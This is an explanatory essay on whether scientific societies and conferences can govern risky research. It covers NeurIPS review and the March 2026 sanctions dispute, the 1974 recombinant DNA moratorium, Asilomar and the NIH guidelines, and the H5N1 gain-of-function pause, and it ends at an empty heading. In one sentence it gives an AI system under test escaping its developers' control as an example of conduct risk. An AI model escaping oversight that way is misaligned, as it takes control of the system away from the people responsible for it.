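# Can Scientific Societies and Conferences Govern Risky AI Research?

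## What scientific societies and conferences do, and what governing research would mean

Some research is dangerous to carry out or to make public. Governments regulate part of it. Scientists have also tried self-governance, making rules for their own field and applying them through their own institutions. In 1974 biologists agreed to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), and the Asilomar conference of 1975 set terms for resuming them. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began to assess some submissions on ethical as well as technical grounds. Whether such efforts can govern risky research depends a good deal on what powers these institutions have and whom they have power over.

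A scientific society is a membership organization for researchers in one field, such as the American Society for Microbiology or the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Its officers are usually members. It publishes journals, holds meetings, gives prizes and often has a code of ethics. A venue is a conference or journal that selects papers, which gives their authors recognition. Journals are the most prestigious venues in most sciences, but in machine learning conferences are, above all NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

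### What they can give and withhold

A foundation based in California runs NeurIPS, but researchers do most of the selecting as volunteers. The conference had 21,575 submissions, 21,921 technical reviewers, 641 ethics reviewers, and about 2,200 "area chairs" and "senior area chairs", who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions (NeurIPS, 2025). It accepted 5,290 papers, about one in four, picked 87 for a talk, and gave a handful of awards. Acceptances, talks and awards matter because universities and companies look at them when they hire and promote. A society can also grant or withdraw membership, honours and office.

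None of this works without researchers' cooperation, as NeurIPS found in March 2026. On 23 March it published a handbook that barred papers from anyone at an institution under US sanctions, saying that its foundation had to obey US law. Two days later the China Computer Federation, also a scientific society, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide services to the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Some researchers elsewhere joined the boycott, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, who announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped taking applications for travel money to the conference,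 and soon afterwards NeurIPS returned to its older, narrower restriction, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS attributed the wider ban to a miscommunication with its lawyers, so it is unclear how much the boycott contributed to the reversal. NeurIPS could not force researchers to submit or review, or set aside US law.

Funders, employers and states have more power over researchers than scientific societies and conferences do. An employer pays the salary, owns the laboratory or the computers, and can end a project at any time. A state can inspect, fine and prosecute, whether or not the researcher cares about recognition. A funder can attach conditions to money before the work begins, and these can be strict. For example, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger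 properties, and prohibits federal funding for the kinds it defines as dangerous. Scientists must state in writing, before they apply, whether their project meets the policy's definition of dangerous research. If work already under way turns out to meet it, they must halt at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists answered no. Failure to recognise and report such work can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-science funds.

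Funders can also stop work while the rules are unsettled. In a July 2026 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the National Institutes of Health kept projects it had already identified as potentially dangerous on hold until it had its own requirements for applying the policy.

Even this has limits. The U.S. government concedes that stopping all privately funded work of this kind would take new legislation, and it only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to set up equivalent oversight. It asks less of journals, saying that their editors "could consider" a stricter review for such manuscripts.

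### Four instruments, and when each one acts

Self-governance mostly uses four instruments. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of research, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. A code of ethics is a standing list of duties that a society or venue imposes on its members or authors. ICLR, for instance, requires all authors to read and follow its code. A publication norm is a shared expectation about which results, details, code or models researchers should publish, delay or withhold. Ethics review assesses a submitted paper on ethical grounds, separately from its technical quality.

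They take hold at different points in the life of a project:

| Stage | Who can most easily stop or alter the work | Instrument of self-governance |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The researchers, their employer | Moratorium, code of ethics |
| Funding | The funder | Moratorium, if funders adopt it |
| Experiment | The employer, a local ethics board, the state | Moratorium, code of ethics |
| Paper | The venue | Ethics review, publication norm |
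| Release of code, data or models | The authors, their employer | Publication norm |

A code of ethics nominally covers every stage, but a society normally enforces it only after somebody complains. Of the four, only a moratorium takes effect mainly before the experiment. A venue's own powers help least with a moratorium, because there is no paper yet to refuse.

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) drew the same contrast in timing in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. They compared the impact statement that NeurIPS had begun to require, in which authors discuss the possible consequences of their work for society, with the practice of funders and of institutional review boards, the local committees that approve research on human subjects. Funders and boards act early, whereas a conference sees the project when it is finished. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues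 (2026) wrote in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that by the time reviewers have leverage, the authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments.

A venue can partly get round this by announcing in advance a condition that authors can meet only at an earlier stage. Prunkl and colleagues describe several ACM conferences on networks and measurement that require studies of users or user data to have a review board's prior approval, so anyone hoping to publish there has a reason to go to the board before the experiment. This depends on another body doing the early checking. Most universities have one for research on human subjects, but there is usually none for the wider social effects of a machine learning method.

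### How a machine learning paper travels

The process very often starts with publication. Authors may post a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has yet assessed, on an online server. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook explicitly allows authors to post preprints under their own names before or during review.

Authors then submit their papers. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) set an abstract deadline of 4 May and scheduled the meeting for December. Organisers can reject a paper at once, without judging its scientific merit, for breaking rules on length, format or anonymity, among other things. This is called desk rejection and is routine. ICLR (2026) counted 779 desk rejections among 19,525 submissions, while authors withdrew another 5,042.

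Reviewers read the remaining papers without learning who wrote them, and authors never learn who reviewed their work. In the NeurIPS (2026) calendar, reviewing ran from 29 May to 25 June, and authors saw the reviews on 22 July. They had until 27 July to answer each review in a rebuttal, and another week to discuss it with the reviewers and the area chair. They could report new results but not submit a revised paper. Reviewers and area chairs then conferred among themselves until 10 August, before the area chairs and senior area chairs decided whether to accept each paper.

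A reviewer or area chair who sees a possible breach of the code of ethics can flag the paper, which sends it to separate ethics reviewers for comment. Under NeurIPS rules, those reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs, who run the selection, can reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality.

Authors usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere. NeurIPS forbids them to submit the same work to a second archival venue while it is still considering the paper, but after a rejection, which roughly three papers in four receive, they are free to try ICML, ICLR or anywhere else. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, since this could reveal the authors, and not to assume that a paper they have seen before is unchanged. These rules are sensible for judging technical work fairly, but they also mean, as Nishi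 and colleagues point out, that the new reviewers may never learn of an ethics flag at the previous venue. Reviewers' judgements vary enough that the new panel may not raise the concern on its own.

### What would count as governing

Written rules are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether they governed anything. That depends on whether behaviour changed, whether the society or venue caused the change, whether the change lasted, and whether it held for those who disagreed.

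A body can pass on the first question and fail on the second, because researchers may drop a line of work for other reasons: the money ran out, a government acted in the same month, or the experiment stopped being interesting. The NeurIPS reversal of March 2026 is a small example of how hard it can be to identify the cause. NeurIPS changed its policy within days of a boycott, but its official explanation doesn't mention the boycott. The question about lasting matters because a halt is easiest at the start, when few people can do the experiment and none has built a career on it. The question about dissenters is probably the most demanding. Researchers who already think an experiment is too dangerous need little governing, and a moratorium that only they observe leaves the experiment to the people least worried about it.

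A body's enforcement capacity is what it can do about dissenters. It depends on whether the body can detect a breach, penalize it, and reach the people who would commit it. Suppose a conference on speech technology bars all work on cloning a stranger's voice from two seconds of audio. Anna builds such a system but describes it in her paper as a general speech model, and the reviewers don't notice, so the conference fails to detect the breach. Ben says openly that he has built one. The conference rejects his paper, but another accepts it four months later and his career doesn't suffer, so the penalty is close to nothing. Carla builds the same thing at a company that sells it and publishes no papers, so the conference cannot reach her.

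The expected loss from breaking a rule is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. If the conference catches one offender in ten, and the penalty hurts as much as losing five papers, Anna's expected loss is half a paper (0.1 × 5). If she acts only out of self-interest, a hidden breach that gains her one paper is worth it. The conference would have to double either its detection rate or the penalty to make her indifferent. Carla's expected loss is zero however harsh the penalty. Many researchers, however, follow rules without making this calculation, because they agree with the rules or care what colleagues think.

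Real venues are closer in their ability to detect violations to the invented one than to the federal funder with its audits. Reviewers at NeurIPS see a paper of nine pages plus appendices, a checklist that the authors fill in themselves, and whatever code the authors upload, but nobody visits the laboratory. The conference therefore depends on authors' candour, and it tells reviewers that they should in general reward authors for being open about possible harms. That is reasonable, but it is hard to combine with punishment, because authors would soon admit fewer harms if a venue penalised them for every one they admitted.

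The penalties for breaching the NeurIPS code can be substantial. NeurIPS may revoke a paper's published status, impose sanctions at future conferences, pass the authors' names to sister conferences and inform their home institutions. The last two penalties rely on other institutions' power. Other venues can block the way out that Ben used, and an employer can affect a career in ways a conference can't.

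A society's reach depends on its membership. Under the enforcement procedures that ACM had in place in 2022, complaints concerned members of ACM and its special interest groups, and a complainant typically had 180 days from the alleged breach to file. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing in ACM's journals and proceedings, or expulsion. If the accused contested the finding, the full council held a hearing and could impose a penalty only if three-fourths of all its members voted for it. ACM kept the proceedings confidential, though it could announce the outcome to its membership. Confidentiality protects people against false accusations, but it also limits the consequences of true ones. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, some in the field want the association to disclose more about the violations it finds.

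### Doing the research and publishing it

A project can be dangerous in two ways, and a venue's refusal affects them very differently. The risk of conduct is the harm that the work itself may do, even if nobody ever writes it up. A virus may infect a laboratory worker and spread, or an AI system under test may escape its developers' control. The risk of publication is that someone else misuses the result, for instance by following a paper's method to make a pathogen or attack a computer network. One experiment can carry both risks. If a virologist makes a flu strain more transmissible, the conduct risk lasts as long as the strain is stored, and the publication risk begins when the method becomes public.

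Rejecting a paper can directly reduce the risk from publication, but only if the decision comes before the information is public. When papers are posted as preprints, it often comes too late. If a method has been online since the spring, rejecting the paper in the autumn denies its authors recognition but leaves the method available.

A venue can reduce the risk from conducting research only by leading researchers to expect a refusal, which may persuade them not to start. Once they have started, the venue can prevent little. Prunkl and colleagues recount a case from the 2015 meeting of SIGCOMM, ACM's conference on computer networks. Researchers had studied internet censorship by making the browsers of thousands of people around the world test which websites they could open, without those people's knowledge or consent. After long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a statement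 at the top noting the ethical controversy. The committee could have refused the paper, but the browsers had already made their requests, and a refusal could not have undone any danger this had created for their owners.

The NeurIPS code of ethics similarly separates harms caused by the research process from harmful consequences for society. Under the research process, it covers fair pay and ethics approval for human participants, and privacy, consent and copyright in datasets. It mentions serious accidents only under societal consequences, as something that may happen when people deploy a system in the real world. It has no separate entry for accidents during the experiment itself, which are the main fear in virology.

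## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and the rules that followed

Fear of a laboratory accident also lay behind the best-known attempt at scientific self-governance. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission, traces it to a project by Janet Mertz, a graduate student under the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford. In 1971 Mertz told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about a plan to splice DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, into a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. SV40 can cause tumours in rodents, and the bacterium that most laboratories used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. One of her instructors, Robert Pollack, rang Berg to talk him out of it. Berg was annoyed, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), but he consulted colleagues and put the work on hold. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that he had wanted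 to wait until he could be sure there was no risk.

One laboratory's restraint did little to prevent risky experiments elsewhere, because the technique was getting easier. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described a method that could join DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, drafted a letter asking for a committee to look into the hazards, and Science printed it that September. The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. By then other laboratories were requesting plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he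 "was really shocked".

In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), published in Science on 26 July, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to form toxins that those strains did not already have. The second was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that colleagues weigh their plans carefully. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory body to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the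 next year. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The organisers invited about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists. Sixty came from outside the United States, and 16 were reporters who agreed to file nothing until the end. On the last evening several lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to speak, described what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed anyone. Grace reports that, by most accounts, this scared the audience into producing recommendations the next day. The lawyer Alexander Capron told Michigan Public (2025) that the legal experts had also warned the scientists that less informed and less sympathetic outsiders would take control if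 they did not take the lead themselves.

The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they doubted that the conference would agree. The participants insisted on one and approved the draft by a large majority. James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among the few who voted against it.

Two principles ran through the final text. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment, such as filters and negative air pressure, keeps organisms in the room. Biological containment means using bacteria and plasmids too feeble to live or spread outside it. The two complement each other, so a laboratory that used a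 demonstrably weaker strain might be able to work with lighter physical precautions. In simplified form, the scheme looked like this:

| Source of the DNA to be put into bacteria | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Minimal: lab coats, no eating or smoking | No special strain |
| Cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms, if the product is not known to be dangerous | Low: restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Safest strain and plasmid available |
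| Warm-blooded animals, above all primates | Moderate: gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure | Strain and plasmid shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| Highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins | Do not attempt yet | Do not attempt yet |

DNA from warm-blooded animals ranked higher because it seemed more likely to contain viruses that can infect people. A fourth level of physical containment, with airlocks and compulsory showers, was for experiments that could produce a highly dangerous organism.

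NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met as soon as the conference ended and adopted the draft as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH released its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

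The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines assigned every kind of experiment a physical and a biological containment level. The physical levels ran from P1, standard microbiological practice, to P4, the precautions for the most dangerous known pathogens. The lowest biological level, EK1, meant the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain weakened so that only about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to verify the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

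A survival rate of one in 100 million is less reassuring for large volumes. A dense culture holds roughly a billion cells per millilitre, so a spill of 10 millilitres would leave about 100 survivors, and a spill of 10 litres about 100,000. The participants at Asilomar had already treated scale as a danger in itself, and wanted colleagues to defer work with more than 10 litres if the product could do harm. Grace reports that the weakened strains also turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed.

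### How far scientists observed the moratorium

Nobody is known to have broken the voluntary moratorium. Cook-Deegan knew of no violation as of 1997, and both Grace and the National Library of Medicine describe compliance as universal. The evidence for universal compliance is rather thin, because nobody was inspecting laboratories between July 1974 and February 1975 and the claim rests largely on the absence of accusations. A breach at UCSF in 1977 stayed out of public view for about half a year, even though scientists then had a formal duty to report breaches, so a quiet breach in 1974 might never have become known.

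Still, compliance was probably high. The field was small, and several of the people best able to do the experiments, including Boyer and Cohen, had signed the letter. The halt lasted only seven months, with a conference already planned to reconsider it. It was also narrow and, according to Grace, the committee kept the list of experiments short partly to make others more likely to accept it.

At least one dissenter seems to have followed the rules. Charles Thomas, a biologist at Harvard Medical School, openly called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary". When investigators later interviewed the researchers in his laboratory, none said that he had ever broken the NIH guidelines. Cook-Deegan concludes that Thomas had also observed the earlier moratorium.

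### Who enforced the guidelines

After 1976, enforcement no longer depended only on colleagues' goodwill, because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold the money. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) borrows terms from the philosophy of language to describe the change. It says that a group without authority had made a promise, and that NIH's adoption turned the promise into something closer to a declaration, binding on the whole field. This slightly overstates NIH's reach, since it could not bind companies, but it fits the universities well. Federal grants made up more than half of Harvard Medical School's budget. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA for Love of Money* (1976) reports that the school prepared to fight Congress over a rule about which students it admitted but quietly accepted the rules on DNA.

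RAC judged which plasmids and bacterial strains were safe enough, and the NIH director then had to certify them. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to oversee the work on site. The scientist in charge of a project had to supervise safety and report problems in writing to the committee and to NIH. Researchers also had to file an agreement with NIH and wait for its permission. The NIH office that administered these rules admitted it was "desperately understaffed", and it depended heavily on scientists to report themselves.

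### The known breaches and what they cost

In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, was racing several other groups to clone the gene for rat insulin. He wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, which worked better than the certified ones. RAC approved it provisionally in mid-January. Ullrich heard this by telephone and went ahead, apparently unaware that the director still had to certify it. He and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept growing and examining the bacteria until at least 3 March.

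William Rutter, the head of the department, then called NIH's deputy director. Rutter later testified that he had handled the call so as to convey the facts without creating a need for formal disclosure. By UCSF's account, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and then cloned the gene again with a certified plasmid. The chair of UCSF's biosafety committee heard rumours through a technician in May. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently heard nothing until September, when a reporter from Science asked about it. Senate hearings followed in November. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action.

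More details emerged in a patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly. In 1995 a federal district court found that the UCSF researchers had knowingly continued to use the products of the forbidden plasmid, had published the resulting data as if they came from the certified one, and had done so out of commercial interest. Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory where Ullrich worked, wrote in his notes of a March 1977 call to the biotechnology company Genentech, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The court refused to enforce the university's patent. This would have been a serious penalty, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1997 (opinion available from Justia). It held that a patent examiner would not have cared about a breach of NIH's guidelines, although it found the claims against Lilly invalid on other grounds. The breach did no damage to safety. Data that arrived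 in May 1977 showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available.

NIH took no action over a forbidden plasmid at UCSF, but it suspended a grant to Thomas, the Harvard sceptic, over a missing form. A graduate student in his laboratory had reported that Thomas was doing P3 experiments in a P2 room, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked to see his papers under the Freedom of Information Act. NIH found that it had no signed agreement on file and barred him from spending the $112,000 grant on recombinant DNA. The suspension lasted five months, until June 1978, when NIH lifted it, having found no sign of unsafe practice, and blamed the confusion on Thomas, Harvard and itself, according to Hays, in *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist*. Cook-Deegan writes that Thomas had tried to hurry Harvard's biosafety committee by leading it to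 believe that its delay was holding up his grants.

The harshest penalties followed a deliberate breach. In July 1980 Martin Cline, who chaired the haematology department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used cells exposed to recombinant DNA to treat two patients with the blood disease thalassaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. UCLA's review board had been considering his proposal for 14 months and rejected it the day after he finished. He had told his collaborators and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. Rumours spread among haematologists and reached NIH. An ethicist there telephoned Cline, who denied everything. The Los Angeles Times first reported the story in October.

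Cline resigned as chair and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to his applications for NIH funding. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation was the main punishment, and an appropriate one if he had acted to gain fame. Cline had also violated the protections for human subjects, a much more serious offence, so it is hard to say how much of his punishment was for breaking the recombinant DNA rules.

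No biosafety committee uncovered any of these cases. The department head at UCSF informally told NIH's deputy director about the breach, but the office in charge of the guidelines apparently learned of it from a reporter. The other two cases came to light through a student, campaigners and gossip.

### Cambridge, Congress and the companies

Rules tied to grants did not reassure everybody. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, Mayor Alfred Vellucci campaigned to ban the research. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium in the summer of 1976 and later extended it by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. A review board made up mostly of non-scientists heard 75 hours of testimony. It concluded unanimously in January 1977 that the work could proceed safely under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and in February the council wrote almost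 all the board's recommendations into law, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Congress enacted none of the legal controls proposed there in the 1970s, but the Cambridge law contradicts the National Library of Medicine's statement that no such proposal by federal, state or local legislators became law.

The board's verdict supports the substance of the NIH guidelines, since people with little stake in the research examined them at length and made few changes. It also weakens one argument for leaving the rules to scientists, because an elected council regulated the research without stopping it for long.

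Members of Congress had introduced two bills by March 1977, and 14 more followed over the next few years. Observers at the time expected one to pass. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons why none did. RAC was already operating and had added non-scientists. Researchers had shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and most came to think an accidental disaster unlikely. The first cloned genes, including the one for insulin, drew attention to the benefits. Scientists led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, also lobbied hard against the bills. According to Grace, Berg attributed the loss of interest in a ban to the prospect of commercial products. Harvard, however, was determined to see federal control of the standards after its friction with the city of Cambridge.

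Companies that took no federal money had no obligation to follow NIH's guidelines. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle had attended Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Grace reports that companies apparently followed the guidelines anyway, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to do so and more money to spend on safety. That is encouraging, but NIH had no grants to withhold from them and so had little means of checking. At UCSF, the hope of a deal with industry had instead been an incentive not to comply.

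### Two readings of the episode

Admirers of Asilomar say that scientists acted quickly, followed the rules, and loosened them as evidence came in. Berg and Singer (1995), who had helped organise the conference, described it in *The recombinant DNA controversy* as the start of an "exceptional era" for science and for public discussion of science policy. Much of the record supports this view. The NIH guidelines came less than two years after the Berg letter, there were few known violations, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

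But the danger turned out to be close to nil, so the episode cannot show that the rules would have contained a real one. Grace gives the example of a dangerous organism that would escape from a laboratory about once a month, and better precautions that halve the chance. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the problem, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

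It is also unclear whether scientists would have accepted a long halt. Some at Asilomar believed science should never be constrained. Berg, Singer and Watson all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be.

The critics include Susan Wright, Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who renewed the criticism in 2025. They object that the organisers kept weapons and social questions off the agenda, and that self-regulation served to forestall legislation.

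The critics are right that the agenda was narrow. The organisers deliberately excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans, and Berg and Baltimore have said that the conference succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific issues. Wain-Hobson reports in *Spineless. Again* that Wright's complaint extends to industrial and medical questions. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer said in 1975 that the meeting had given no explicit thought to the wider social and ethical implications, according to Inf'OGM (2025). Krimsky argued that even the discussion of hazards was too narrow, because participants considered the experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial ventures and misuse. One working group did warn of military applications and recommend a treaty against them, but the published summary never mentions weapons and has only one sentence on the future risks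 of large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture.

The critics' claim that scientists were trying to avoid legislation is stronger for 1977 than for 1974. In 1974 Berg's committee asked a government agency to write guidelines, which suggests it was not trying to keep the government out. By the end of Asilomar the lawyers had spelled out the threat of outside control, and both participants and critics have called it a large motive. In 1977 avoiding a strict law was a deliberate strategy. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, worked to keep review flexible and in the hands of research institutions, while Halvorson and others lobbied against the bills.

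Cook-Deegan thinks that if news of the UCSF breach had come out in the spring of 1977, it might have wrecked Fredrickson's plan and led to a stricter law. Congress learned of the breach that November and still passed no law, so he may overrate the effect. Even so, legislators lacked the most relevant piece of evidence while they were deciding whether to trust scientists. Cook-Deegan also believes that a rigid statute would have been a serious error, given how useful and safe the research proved, though scientists had much less evidence of that safety in early 1977.

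### Berg's doubts, and the meeting of 2025

Berg did not expect the model to work everywhere. In Grace's summary, his advice to scientists working on public money was to win the public over early, before companies had a stake in the research. A likely reason is that the guidelines worked largely through grants, and a funder has far less to withhold in a field where companies do most of the research. The good behaviour of companies in the 1970s is weak evidence against Berg's view, because public funding still dominated the field when NIH wrote the rules.

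He also thought such a conference suited scientific questions better than moral ones, such as those about stem cells. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes the 2008 essay, in which he wrote that a meeting seeking consensus among very contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". The astronomer Martin Rees, also cited by Grace, suspects that agreement came more easily in 1975 because the field was smaller and less competitive.

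The Asilomar name nevertheless kept its appeal. AI researchers drew up a set of principles there in 2017, and in February 2025 Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute held an anniversary summit there, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The summit's organizers invited a broader group than in 1975 and made biological weapons one of the themes, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

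The summit reached no common conclusion on self-governance, and its format did not require one. Participants drafted separate statements called "entreaties", each needing at least 30 participants as authors or endorsers, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. That was about a tenth of those present. Twenty-seven passed, including one on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* presents them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. The repository that holds them defines an entreaty as "a humble but urgent request for engagement". Compliance is voluntary, and the 1975 statement was also little more than a request until NIH made it a condition of its grants.

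During the summit, civil society groups and academics issued an open statement challenging the legitimacy of any policy it might propose. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, reported the statement in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), under a headline that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves. One critic who attended had hoped for more self-regulation. In an account on GMWatch's site, this participant argued that scientists had missed a rare chance to take self-regulation further, since the new US government was unlikely to regulate much. The participant recalled hearing from scientists there, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast."

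## Gain-of-function research: from a voluntary pause to a federal funding ban

In 1974 biologists feared that they might accidentally give a dangerous germ a property that could make it worse. In 2011 two laboratories did so deliberately with H5N1, a bird flu virus that had devastated flocks and sometimes infected people in contact with birds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security* counted about 600 human cases in the ten years to 2013, with a death rate of up to 60% among laboratory-confirmed cases. H5N1 had not caused a pandemic because it did not pass readily from person to person.

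With US government funding, Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people. The results suggested that H5N1 might be able to adapt to mammals in nature, which helps in deciding which strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare. The experiments did not establish whether the new viruses would spread among people, or how deadly they would be if they did.

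Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid" and its result "very bad news", and said this was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press reported this enthusiastically. Critics feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory and that publishing the method would let others make it.

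### The advice to redact

Fouchier had submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research open to misuse, reviewed both. It had up to 25 voting members, including microbiologists and specialists in law enforcement and scientific publishing. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results because of possible misuse once they had been submitted.

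The board advised the journals to publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports that the government passed this request on to them on 20 December. Researchers with a legitimate need would still get the full methods.

In March 2012 the board met again and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of one revised paper, and by 12 to 6 to recommend full publication of the other, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both papers were published by the summer. The board had no legal authority over the journals, but it could delay publication for a few months by asking.

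The Dutch government believed it had legal authority over the manuscript, because sending it to a journal abroad counted as exporting sensitive technology, for which European Union rules required a licence. Fouchier objected that this was basic research, but he applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His employer then challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether the requirement applied. Although the government let this paper through, an export licence requirement can stop a paper before anyone has read it, which ethics review at a venue can't do.

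### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012, while the argument over redaction continued, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in H5N1 studies, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Fouchier, Kawaoka and others working in North America, Europe and East Asia signed the letter, which Science and Nature both printed. They defended the research as safe and important, and said they wanted to give governments and organisations time to work out how to handle it.

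The pause was narrow. The signatories promised not to do research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and not to experiment with the live viruses already shown to spread among ferrets. They could still do other work on H5N1 and make other flu viruses more transmissible. The pause also did not cover publication, so the two papers that had caused the alarm came out during it.

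A meeting at the World Health Organization that February recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety conditions for the work, and the researchers agreed. The pause would now end when a condition was met rather than on a fixed date, but nobody had specified how many countries had to meet it.

In October, three of the signatories, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to hold everyone back until every country had decided what precautions to require. A Dutch advisory commission had found the existing precautions in Rotterdam adequate. Canada had decided to require the highest containment level for such viruses, and the United States had not yet decided. The three scientists advised researchers in undecided countries to keep waiting.

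In January 2013, a year after the first letter, its 39 signatories and one new one declared the pause over. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* acknowledged that the research carried risks, but argued that the benefits were greater because a virus of this kind might emerge in nature anyway. The Federation of American Scientists reported, however, that American research remained on hold while the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) drafted rules for funding it.

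NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had meanwhile recommended extra precautions for the American laboratories, including working in pairs, offering staff an H5N1 vaccine, and keeping them away from susceptible birds for five days after handling the virus. The committee decided against restricting the work to the highest containment level because few laboratories in the world had it and the restriction would slow research.

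### What the pause achieved

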